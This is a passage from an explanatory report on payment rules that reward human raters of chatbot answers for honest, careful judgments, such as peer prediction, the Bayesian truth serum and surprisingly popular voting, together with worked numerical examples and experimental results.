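| "Unsafe" | $0.24 | $0.70 |
| "Safe" | −$0.23 | $0.91 |

If the other rater is honest, a rater who perceives a danger expects 53 cents for reporting it and 47 cents for hiding it. A rater who perceives none expects 66 cents for saying "safe" and 60 cents for saying "unsafe". Honesty is now an equilibrium even though dangers are rare.

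To fill in the table, the firm has to know how often raters will perceive a danger and how strongly one rater's signal predicts another's, which it will seldom know for a new kind of question. Raters can also still earn more by always saying "safe" (91 cents each) than by being honest (63 cents on average). Kong and colleagues showed how to adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium when there are two possible signals. However, the firm still needs to know the probabilities, and one signal has to be more common than the other, which is not the case when raters compare two answers in random order.

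### A penalty for matching by chance

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make constant answers unprofitable that requires almost no knowledge of these probabilities. Each rater judges several questions. A rater earns $1 for giving the same answer as a second rater on a question they share, but loses $1 if that answer also matches the second rater's answer to a different question. The penalty offsets the reward for agreement that would have occurred by chance.

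In the first example, honest raters match 68% of the time on the shared question and 50% of the time across different questions, so each earns $0.68 − $0.50 = $0.18 on average. Raters who always say "A" match every time on shared and different questions alike, so they earn $1 − $1 = $0. Raters who guess at random also average $0. If everyone reported the opposite of what they saw, they would earn the same $0.18 as honest raters, but they would have little reason to coordinate on doing so.

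The penalty also removes the incentive to hide rare dangers. Raters say "unsafe" 26% of the time overall, so someone who perceives a danger expects to earn 0.38 − 0.26 = $0.12 by reporting it and to lose $0.12 by hiding it. The firm did not have to calculate anything in advance.

However, the average gain of $0.18 per comparison is much less than the $1.25 of extra time that careful reading takes. To cover that time, the firm would have to raise the bonus and the penalty from $1 to about $7. Over 100 comparisons, a careful rater would then earn about $125 from these payments, with a standard deviation of roughly $47. A rater could lose money on many individual comparisons, so the firm would probably need to add base pay.

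### More categories and other payment rules

With three or more possible answers, different reports can still reflect similar judgments. Imagine that raters label answers safe, borderline or dangerous, and that pairs of honest raters give these combinations:

| First rater | Second: safe | Second: borderline | Second: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Borderline | 8% | 10% | 7% |
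| Dangerous | 2% | 7% | 16% |

If the firm pays only for exact matches and subtracts the matches expected by chance, honest raters earn 0.285 on average. They earn more, 0.30, if both call every borderline answer dangerous, even though their ratings then no longer distinguish borderline answers from dangerous ones.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, removed this gain with a rule called correlated agreement. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) explain the rule in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*. The firm first finds which pairs of labels two raters give to the same question more often than chance would predict. It then pays $1 if two raters' labels on a shared question form such a pair, and subtracts $1 if their labels on two different questions do. In the example, one rater says "borderline" and the other "dangerous"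 in 7% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so that combination counts as a match. Honest raters now earn $0.30 on average, and they can no longer earn more by merging the two labels. The firm can estimate which pairs count from the raters' reports without giving raters a new reason to misreport.

But raters who merge the labels don't earn less either. Correlated agreement is in general only "informed truthful", which means that no strategy earns more than honesty and that ignoring one's signals earns strictly less. The two-answer rule has the stronger property that honesty earns strictly more than any other strategy except a consistent relabelling, such as everyone swapping A and B.

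Kong's 2020 determinant mechanism gives a stronger guarantee for two-answer questions. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, explain its simplest version, in which two raters answer the same four questions. The firm splits the questions into two pairs. A pair scores 0 if either rater gave the same answer to both of its questions. Otherwise, it scores 1 if the raters agreed on both questions and −1 if they disagreed on both. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. Honesty is a best strategy whatever the other rater does, provided each rater uses the same strategy on every question.

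The payments that provide that guarantee are very noisy. For honest raters who are right 80% of the time, each pair of questions scores 0.18 on average, so the product averages 0.18², or about 0.03. The payment is zero on 92% of sets of four questions. To cover $5 of effort per set, the firm would have to multiply the payments by about $154.

A third rule needs only one question per rater. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) has the firm publish how common each report has been so far and pay raters more for matching another rater on a rarer one. If "unsafe" makes up 26% of past reports, a match on it pays 1/0.26 = $3.85, while a match on "safe" pays 1/0.74 = $1.35. A rater who sees a danger expects $1.48 for reporting it and $0.83 for hiding it. A rater who hasn't read the AI's answer expects $1 for either report.

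Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this rule if the published frequencies are close to what raters already believed, and if perceiving a danger raises a rater's estimate of how common "unsafe" reports are by a larger factor than their estimate for any other answer. Raters don't have to update their beliefs by the same amount. If the published figures are wrong, some raters will misreport, but only by choosing answers they think the tally underrepresents. Faltings and colleagues prove that the tally still becomes accurate if raters' beliefs are closer to the truth than the tally is. But they point out that such misreporting often leads everyone to give the same answer. If all raters said "unsafe", each would earn $3.85 until the published tally reflected their reports.

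Other rules, including the Bayesian truth serum, also ask raters to predict one another's answers.

### Paying for comparisons

Methods that use matches across different questions usually assume that the questions are alike before anyone answers them. Mandal and colleagues give an example with three kinds of yes-or-no question where this assumption fails. Under a simple extension of correlated agreement, honest raters lose 0.08 on average, while someone who always gives the same answer gains about 0.15. Mandal and colleagues' fix adjusts the penalty for how common each answer is on each kind of question, but it assumes that signals on different questions are independent.

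Comparisons violate that assumption. If A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection in a payment rule that requires only one comparison from each rater.

Suppose a rater compares A with B and thinks A is better. A is then probably a fairly good answer and B a fairly poor one, so a third answer, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The firm finds a second rater who compared C with B and a third who compared C with A. It records each report as +1 if the first-named answer won and −1 if it lost. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three reports, the first rater receives:

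s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

This is the same as paying $2 for matching the second rater and charging $2 for matching the third. If nobody makes mistakes, all rankings of the three answers are equally likely, and A really is better than B, there are three possibilities:

| True ranking | Second rater (C against B) | Third rater (C against A) | Pay for saying A | Pay for saying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | C wins | C wins | 0 | 0 |
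| A, C, B | C wins | C loses | +$2 | −$2 |
| A, B, C | C loses | C loses | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus and charge of $2, a rater who answers honestly earns $0.67 on average, and one who lies loses $0.67. If everyone always picks the first-named answer, the bonus and charge cancel and they earn nothing. With a bonus and charge of $1, as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest rater would earn $0.33. If every rater independently gets each comparison right only 80% of the time, the average for honest raters falls from $0.67 to $0.24 with the $2 amounts, or from $0.33 to $0.12 with the $1 amounts.

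Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. Only one other pays as much, in which every rater reports the opposite of their judgment. Raters might still earn more by coordinating on different strategies, though this would be harder to arrange. The firm also has to collect comparisons in linked sets of three. It can always do this by adding comparisons to those it planned, but in the worst case the total becomes six times larger.

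The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C more often than either of those. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. Real raters may not behave this way. They might choose easily between two similar answers but hesitate between two that differ in every respect, such as a curt, correct one and a long, warm one. In one of the paper's examples, the better answer wins 90% of comparisons between neighbours in the ranking but only 60% between the best and the worst. In that case, honest raters would lose about 0.21 on average.

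A second assumption is that all raters perceive the answers in the same way apart from random noise, so it doesn't matter who makes each comparison. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for the quality of language models' answers but not for polarised opinions. Experts and lay raters can be polarised about quality too. If two lay raters rank the answers in exactly the opposite order to an expert, the expert loses 2/3 for answering honestly instead of gaining 2/3.

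To test the rule on real preferences, Chen and colleagues used rankings of ten kinds of sushi and calculated what each person would have earned. In a group of 249 people with similar backgrounds, honest answers would have earned 0.137 on average, and 76% of people would have had a net gain. With random answers, about half would have. The results for all 5,000 people in the dataset were almost the same, at 0.138 and 78.5%. In the smaller group, only 69% of sets of three sushi types met the strong transitivity condition, so the rule seems to work even when the condition is sometimes violated.

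Still, nearly a quarter of the group would have lost money by being honest. Some of this was chance, because each person's result was an average of only 100 random draws, but people with unusual tastes probably lost more often. The test also used rankings people had already given, so it can't show whether the payments would make anyone more honest or careful.

A second test, on data from the music site Last.fm, applied the same kind of bonus and charge to friendships instead of comparisons. People reported whether they listened to an artist, earning a bonus for matching a friend and paying a charge for matching a non-friend. Honest answers about Lady Gaga would have earned 0.37 on average, and random ones close to zero. Honest answers about the Beatles would have averaged only 0.137. The approach therefore also works for tasks other than comparisons if the firm can identify one person who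 is more likely than another to agree with the rater.

### When lay raters follow the same cue

These guarantees usually assume that each rater has only one signal, the one the firm wants. But raters also see an answer's length, formatting and number of links. Suppose every lay rater in a pool chooses the longer answer, which is right 60% of the time, while an expert who reads carefully is right 95% of the time. Each answer is equally likely to be longer.

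If the firm uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and matches the expert with a lay rater, an honest expert agrees with the lay rater 59% of the time, when both are right (0.95 × 0.60) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.40). After subtracting chance agreement of 50%, the expert earns 0.09. If the expert ignored the content and chose the longer answer, as the lay rater does, they would agree every time and the expert would earn 0.50, more than five times as much.

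An expert has more reason to be honest if some of the other raters are honest experts. But honesty pays as well as following the cue only if the expert has at least a 57% chance of being matched with one of them. Lay raters usually outnumber experts, so random matching is unlikely to give the expert that chance.

The comparison rule has the same weakness. Raters who all rank by length always agree, so they earn the full 0.67 on Chen and colleagues' scale, while honest raters who are right 80% of the time earn 0.24.

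### Spot checks against peer prediction

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no payment rule can avoid this problem in every situation if it uses only raters' reports and works without advance knowledge of how their signals are distributed. If careful reading and noticing a shared cue produce signals with the same statistical pattern, such a rule pays the same for both. Only careful reading takes effort, so every rater then prefers the equilibrium in which everyone follows the cue.

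Spot checks can stop raters from relying on the cue because they compare reports with a trusted judgment. Gao and colleagues compare paying a flat amount for the answers the firm doesn't check with paying for them by peer prediction. They prove that, under fairly natural conditions, all the general-purpose peer-prediction rules they knew of need at least as many checks as flat pay, even though peer prediction uses additional information.

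For example, suppose every rater can be right 95% of the time by reading carefully, at a cost of $1.25, or 60% of the time by judging by length, at no cost. On checked answers, the firm pays $20 for matching the verified answer and subtracts $20 for a chance match. A careful rater is paid $9 on average and one who judges by length is paid $2, so careful reading brings in $7 more per checked answer.

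| Payment on unchecked answers | Share to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 18% | Careful reading pays, whatever others do |
| Peer prediction with $20 payments | 35% | Everyone earns more if all are careful than if all follow length |
| Peer prediction with $20 payments | 62% | Careful reading pays even if all others follow length |

Flat pay needs fewer spot checks than peer prediction because the firm can persuade each rater to read the answers without having to change what the others do. Under peer prediction, a rater who starts reading while the others judge by length loses 0.41 × $20 = $8.20 on each unchecked answer, and the spot checks have to make up for that loss.

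Gao and colleagues treat rewards as free, like marks for students who grade each other's essays. A firm that pays cash could raise the payment for each checked answer from $20 to $100 and check fewer than 4% of all answers, but raters' pay would then depend more on chance. The result strongly favours spot checks where the firm can get trusted answers, as it can for drug doses. Patients' own reactions have no trusted answers, so there the firm has to choose between peer prediction and flat pay.

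### When the shared cue is a chatbot

A chatbot is a stronger shared cue than length because it can give a verdict on almost any question and will often be right. Suppose every other rater copies a chatbot that picks the better answer 90% of the time and gives them all the same verdict. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater who is right 80% of the time earns 0.24 by answering honestly and 0.50 by copying the chatbot too. Even an expert who is right 95% of the time, more often than the chatbot, earns only 0.36 by answering honestly instead of copying the chatbot's mistakes.

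The firm would get labels that are 90% accurate, but it could have bought them from the chatbot directly, and adding raters wouldn't correct the other 10%.

If the firm knows which chatbot raters are likely to use, it can get the chatbot's verdicts and change how it calculates the penalty. Whenever the chatbot picks A on the shared question, the firm chooses the other question from those where the chatbot also picked A. Someone who copies the chatbot then matches other copiers on both questions and earns nothing. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time still earn about 0.06, because their judgments contain information that the chatbot's verdict doesn't.

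The payments would have to be nearly three times as large to cover the same effort. An honest rater matched with a copier would also earn nothing, so this adjustment removes the reward for copying but rewards honesty only when other raters are honest too. The adjustment will work less well if raters consult different chatbots or phrase their requests in ways that change the verdict. The firm could make the same adjustment for length, which it can measure exactly.

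### Matching raters with similar raters

If raters differ in taste or ability, the firm can adjust how it pays each kind of rater. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2019), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, extend correlated agreement by grouping raters by their reports, much as Dawid and Skene's algorithm estimates each rater's pattern of errors. The firm can then decide which pairs of labels count as a match for each combination of groups. For example, if trained readers tended to like the stories that general readers disliked, opposite choices would count as a match between those groups, and neither group would lose by being honest.

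The guarantee is approximate: no strategy can earn a rater more than a small margin above what honesty earns. Agarwal and colleagues found the margin reasonable on real data, even with few groups. But grouping does not remove the incentive to follow cues such as length. Experts agree more often than chance with raters who pick the longer answer, so agreement between them still counts as a match, and the expert still earns more by choosing the longer answer.

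Matching experts only with other experts works better. Two honest experts who are each right 95% of the time earn 0.405 each under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, while an expert who picks the longer answer when the other stays honest earns 0.09. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although the experts could earn 0.50 each if they all chose the longer answer. The firm also needs enough experts to judge the same questions, and a second expert's judgment could cost another $30 per comparison.

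Paying experts for matching another expert and charging them for matching a lay rater on the same question would discourage them from choosing answers by length, but it would also encourage them to contradict the lay raters. If the lay raters always choose the longer answer, an honest expert earns 0.315, while one who always chooses the shorter answer earns 0.41. Basing the penalty on a different question avoids this problem.

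When experts disagree on principle, peer payments reward the standards most of them share, so an expert with unusual standards can earn less even when compared only with other experts. Under a rule that subtracts chance agreement, the psychiatrist who gave almost every chatbot response the same score for boundaries would earn almost nothing for those scores, however carefully they read each response.

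### When raters perceive more than the form allows

A form may offer only "safe" and "unsafe", but raters perceive degrees of danger. Frongillo and colleagues analyse a case where each rater's perception, or signal, can be any number, with 0 for a typical answer and higher numbers for more dangerous ones. Raters perceive the same underlying danger with some individual noise. The firm tells them to report "unsafe" when their signal is above a certain threshold.

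Under output agreement, that threshold tends to drift. Suppose it is 0.1 and a rater perceives a danger of 0.11. Extreme signals partly reflect noise, so the rater should expect a second rater's signal to be a little closer to 0. In the paper's example, the chance that the second rater is also above the threshold is only 48%, so the first rater does better to say "safe". If people near the threshold all do this, the threshold rises to, say, 0.13. The same reasoning then applies again, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone says "safe" to everything.

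Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse but moves the threshold to the middle. If the firm wants raters to flag the most dangerous 10% of answers, a rater who judges an answer to be exactly at that threshold has a 23% chance of matching another rater's "unsafe" report. Only 10% of all reports are "unsafe", so reporting "unsafe" earns 0.23 − 0.10 = 0.13 on average. Raters also gain by flagging answers they judge slightly less dangerous, so the threshold falls until they flag half of all answers. The determinant mechanism has the same stable threshold in this model. The firm can therefore pay for consistent reports, but it has little control over how dangerous an answer must be for raters to call it "unsafe".

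Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking raters for finer reports and converting them afterwards. Raters might choose from four levels of danger, and correlated agreement would count adjacent levels as a match. In one simulation with fairly noisy signals, this produced stable thresholds at −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The firm could treat roughly the top 30%, 50% or 70% of answers as unsafe. That gives the firm more control, but it still couldn't pick out only the worst 10%.

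This drift should matter less for comparisons. When the firm shows two answers in random order, raters already choose each position about half the time, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would push them toward that same rate.

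## Asking raters to predict other raters' answers

Some payment rules work only if the firm knows in advance how often raters will perceive a danger. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, gets this information from the raters. Each rater gives an answer, then predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The firm can use the predictions to pay raters and, with a related rule, to find the right answer when most raters are wrong.

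### The two parts of the score

The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. If x_k is the share of raters who gave answer k, and g_k is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions of that share, a rater who gave answer k receives:

ln(x_k / g_k)

The second part rewards accurate predictions. If the rater predicted a share q_j for each answer j, they also receive the sum, over all the answers, of:

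x_j × ln(q_j / x_j)

This sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If 80% of raters say yes, a rater who predicted 76% loses less than 0.01, and one who predicted 34% loses 0.45.

Raters benefit from answering honestly because a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Suppose a firm asks patients whether a chatbot's answer sounds condescending. All the patients start out believing there is a 70% chance that 80% of patients find it condescending, and a 30% chance that only 10% do. A patient who finds it condescending considers the 80% figure even more likely, and expects 76% of the others to find it condescending too. A patient who doesn't find it condescending expects only 34% of the others to. Both therefore expect their own opinion to be more common than patients predict on average, because the average includes the lower predictions of people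 who disagree.

In a large pool where everyone else is honest, they can expect these scores for their answers:

| The patient's real opinion | Expected score if honest | Expected score if not |
|---|---|---|
| Condescending | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Not condescending | 0.14 | −0.79 |

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the firm did not need to know the 70%, 80% or 10%. Unlike output agreement, the serum can also reward an expert for a rare answer. If 5% of raters label a picture "Iberian lynx" and the predictions for that label average 1%, each rater who chose it earns ln 5, or about 1.6. But Lehmann points out that, as with other peer payments, some dishonest equilibria pay at least as much as honesty. Lehmann also finds only limited and generally weak evidence that such payments make people more truthful.

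### Small pools and different beliefs

The serum's guarantee requires a large pool of raters. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that it can fail with only three, using the same probabilities as in the example about condescension. A rater who finds the answer condescending expects to lose 0.45 by being honest and to gain 0.30 by lying. When the firm scores this rater, it calculates each actual share from one other rater's vote plus one imaginary vote for each answer, which prevents a share of zero. The share can then only be one third or two thirds. Even two thirds is less than the 76% that honest raters predict, so the more common answer never looks surprisingly common. The number of raters needed depends on what the raters believe, which the firm doesn't know.

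Witkowski and Parkes's version is for yes-or-no questions and works with three or more raters. To score rater 1, the firm takes rater 2's prediction and moves it up if rater 1 said yes, or down if rater 1 said no. It moves the prediction by its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. The firm then scores both this adjusted prediction and rater 1's own prediction against rater 3's answer. A prediction of y scores 2y − y² if rater 3 says yes and 1 − y² if rater 3 says no.

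Suppose raters 1 and 3 find the answer condescending, while rater 2 doesn't and predicts that 34% of raters will. Rater 1's "yes" moves rater 2's prediction up to 68%, which earns rater 1 a payment of 0.90. Rater 1's own prediction of 76% earns another 0.94. Before knowing the others' answers, rater 1 would expect to earn 0.79 from the adjusted prediction by answering honestly and 0.66 by lying. Payments are never negative, whereas under the original serum a rater who predicts 0% or 100% can lose an unlimited amount. According to Lehmann, later versions handle more than two possible answers or work with as few as two raters.

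All these versions assume a common prior, meaning that raters start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they then perceive. Lehmann notes that in published datasets people's prior beliefs often differ greatly, and they probably will in a mixed pool. Suppose a pharmacist spots an error and expects 10% of raters to report it, but the lay raters, who have a higher opinion of each other, predict 20%. If she knows this, she should expect to lose money by reporting the error. Witkowski and Parkes describe a version without this assumption, but the firm has to question raters both before and after they form their opinion. It could ask for a prediction when raters have seen only the user's question, and again after they have read the answer.

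### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Paying raters and combining their answers are separate decisions. A firm can pay raters using the Bayesian truth serum and take the majority answer, or pay a flat fee and use raters' predictions only to combine their answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed combining answers by choosing the one that is more popular than people predicted.

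The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people know only that it is a large, historic city in the state, and say yes. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and realise that most people will get it wrong. Suppose that 65% say yes, but people predicted on average that 75% would. "No" then has 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule chooses "no". If 75% and 25% are also the geometric means of the predictions, the truth serum would score "no" at 0.34 and "yes" at −0.14.

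To see why this works, imagine that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know these figures but are unsure of the answer will predict something in between. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is 60%, lower than the predictions. A majority vote fails because "yes" wins in both cases.

Weighting votes by confidence can't solve the problem in general. Prelec and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases, one for Philadelphia and one for Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. Only the predictions differ:

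| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

This rule could help with a mixed pool because the firm doesn't have to certify anyone as an expert. PsyPost reports Seung's view that the rule is still democratic because it assumes that someone has the specialised information without assuming who. The rule also works on a single question, while Dawid and Skene's algorithm needs many questions to estimate who is reliable and can go wrong when lay raters share a mistake.

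### Tests of the rule

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, where it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the most confident supporters, but that difference could be due to chance.

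The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia questions answered by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The capitals questions suited the rule because each one asked about a state's largest city and so contained the same misleading cue. On 81% of the trivia questions, the workers' average predictions were between 40% and 60%, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority. The trivia study was the closest to ordinary lay rating, so a developer can probably expect a modest gain.

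The rule also helped experts, in this case art professionals judging whether works were worth more than $30,000. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance of doing so. All of them knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for each person. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. Doctors who know that dangerous answers are rare could make the same mistake in a majority vote.

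Later tests on sports and elections were less impressive. In a corrigendum to *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi report that the rule picked 170 of 256 American football winners when it used predictions by people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. They describe this as slightly worse than those people's most common predictions. In one game, 22% of them picked the Cleveland Browns and the average prediction of that share was 20%, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost. With 100 voters, a share of 22% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a 2-point gap could easily be chance.

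*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, students with top quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
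| US elections, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections, workers with top quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The two methods never differed by more than seven games or races, so chance could explain much of the difference. The rule did better than the majority in all three groups that had shown their knowledge on a quiz, and worse among self-declared experts. A short test may therefore be useful, though the rule doesn't require one. Sports results are also a hard case for the rule, because nobody knows who will win in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

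Other methods weight forecasts using predictions of other people's views. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) combined people's probability estimates this way in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*. On 500 yes-or-no problems at five levels of difficulty, their method significantly outperformed the existing approaches they tried.

### Rankings and language models

Raters who rank many answers can't predict how common each possible ranking will be. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, avoided this problem by showing people only five items at a time. In their study, 432 online workers ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by price, with 36 items of each kind. The most successful method applied the surprisingly popular rule to each set of five, then combined the corrected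 results into a full ranking.

This ranking was closer to the truth than those from standard voting rules that used only the votes. The difference was largest for paintings, where specialised knowledge matters most. The researchers estimated that fewer than 20% of participants were experts. Asking people to choose their top two items and predict other voters' top two worked about as well as asking for full rankings. In theory, however, the method fails if there are too few experts or the other voters are too inaccurate. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) continues the theoretical work on full and partial rankings.

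The rule did worse than majority voting when language models were the raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* estimated the models' predictions from how often they agreed on many questions, instead of asking for the predictions directly. In a simulation with two possible answers and four raters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote.

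In an example from the same paper, two raters are always right and the other two guess. If the guessers both choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The two reliable raters always agree, so each one's vote is easy to predict from the other's. The rule discounts their votes for being predictable and chooses the wrong answer. The same could happen to two pharmacists among lay raters who are guessing. A developer using the rule should therefore ask raters how they expect others to answer the particular question, instead of calculating predictions from past agreement.

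The researchers suggest that the rule corrects for biases that are much weaker in language models than in human crowds. They also tried a reversed version, which uses the predictions each model would have made if it had given a different answer. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the reversed version was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote.

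### A fluent wrong answer

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A is fluent and well organised, and says a few days of ibuprofen with food will be fine. Answer B is short and clumsy, but warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Of 100 raters, 70 choose A. The 30 who choose B include a few pharmacists and some people who have taken warfarin.

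Raters who chose A predict on average that 85% of the pool will choose it, and those who chose B predict 79%. The overall average is 0.70 × 85 + 0.30 × 79, or about 83%. A receives 70% of the votes, less than the predicted 83%, while B receives 30%, more than the predicted 17%. The rule therefore chooses B, and the truth serum would give a score of 0.59 for B and −0.17 for A. A reward model trained on the raw votes would learn to favour A.

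The predictions make sense if raters think that about 90% of people choose a fluent answer when it is right and about 70% when it is wrong. With these predictions, the rule chooses A only if more than 84% of raters vote for it. The table shows how often the rule would be right with different numbers of raters.

| Raters | B is right, 70% favour A | A is right, 90% favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 59% |
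| 20 | 89% | 87% |
| 100 | over 99% | 96% |

With five raters, one vote is enough for B to win, so the rule often overturns a correct majority. It needs perhaps 20 raters to work well on both kinds of question, and most comparisons have far fewer.

### When the rule picks the wrong answer

If no rater knows that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, the votes for B reflect something else, such as a preference for short answers. The rule will still choose an answer, which may be wrong. It can also favour a mistake that is more common than people expect. If 15% of raters believe a health myth but raters predict, on average, that 8% will, the rule chooses the myth.

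Experts may also be poor at predicting lay opinion. Suppose the raters who chose B think the danger is so well known that only 30% of people will choose A. The average prediction for A falls to 68.5%, below its actual 70%, so A wins. Raters who find the prediction too hard and answer 50% have a similar effect. Both errors bring the result closer to a majority vote, so the main harm is that the developer loses the benefit of asking for predictions. A more serious error occurs when a correct majority overestimates how many people agree with it. If 90% of raters correctly choose A but the average prediction is 93%, the rule rejects their answer.

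Questions of taste have no right answer for the rule to find. If 70% of patients prefer a formal tone and people expected 83% to, the informal tone is more popular than expected, but that is no reason to give it to everyone. The developer should keep the percentages. It can still pay patients by the truth serum, which rewards honest opinions without treating any of them as correct.

If predicting other raters' answers takes one minute, it adds $0.25 to the $1.50 cost of a lay judgment. Twenty raters then cost $35 per comparison, and in the warfarin example they are right just under 90% of the time. An expert who is right 90% of the time costs $30 at the highest rate considered earlier and $8.60 at Mercor's average. The developer could save a little by asking only a random half of the raters for predictions, since the rule needs only the average prediction.

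The rule therefore makes the most sense when the developer doesn't know what kind of expert a question needs, or already has many lay votes on it. The developer could also send a question to an expert whenever a minority is clearly larger than predicted, instead of reversing the majority automatically. That would catch some mistakes that lay raters share, and the expert could still reject a health myth.

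## What happened when peer-based payments were tried

Under most of these payment rules, honesty is an equilibrium, but so are several kinds of useless answer, and it isn't clear from theory which real raters will choose. Researchers have tried the rules on crowdworkers, students, farmers and small traders, and more recently on language models.

### The candy experiment

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled experiment on which equilibrium people choose under peer prediction. They recruited 3,533 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including those in a pilot, and 1,988 of them played the main game. Players imagined being children trick-or-treating. The children visit one of two houses, each equally likely. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then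 asks all the children what they got and pays each one based on their own claim and the others' claims.

The sweet stands for a rater's signal and the claim for the report. In the first version, three people played together, and the clown compared each claim with that of one other player:

| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
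| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player holding M&M's expects $0.92 for reporting M&M's and $0.67 for claiming gummy bears. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays an average of $0.91 a round. But players earn $1.20 each per round if they all always claim gummy bears, and $1.50 if they all always claim M&M's. Everyone received $1 for taking part plus their average reward per round, so coordinating could raise a player's total pay by almost a third. Players stayed in the same group for 20 rounds (30 in one version) and saw a summary of earlier claims, but they could not talk to each other.

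The researchers ran five versions and used a statistical model to infer from each player's claims whether the player was being honest, repeating one answer or doing something else.

| Version | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The payments above | About 46% (all M&M's) | 5% |
| 2. $1.50 for any match, $0.10 otherwise | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
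| 3. Four players, no stable unanimous answer | Under 5% (a fixed three-to-one split) | None |
| 4. Four players, unanimous answers pay $0.15 and honesty $0.50 | Under 2% | None |
| 5. A fixed $0.90 a round, playing alone | Not applicable | Two-thirds of players were always honest |

In the first version, about a third of players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third started doing so during the game. In the second, always claiming M&M's paid the same as always claiming gummy bears, but players worked out that gummy bears were slightly more common and coordinated on claiming those. Some explained this in a survey afterwards.

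Gao and colleagues' third and fourth versions are more worrying for anyone designing a better rule. These versions made constant answers unstable or unprofitable, and players mostly stopped coordinating on them, but only 16% to 20% were honest throughout. In the third version, more than half used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't make sense of the payment table. Raters might respond in the same way to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which also makes constant answers unprofitable.

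There are good reasons not to generalize from this result. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, while comparing two answers carefully takes minutes, so fixed pay had an advantage here that it would lose in harder work. Playing many rounds with the same people also made coordination easy to learn, whereas a firm could match raters with new partners each time. The researchers raise both points. They had also told players plainly that false claims were acceptable. People on fixed pay played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of playing with others.

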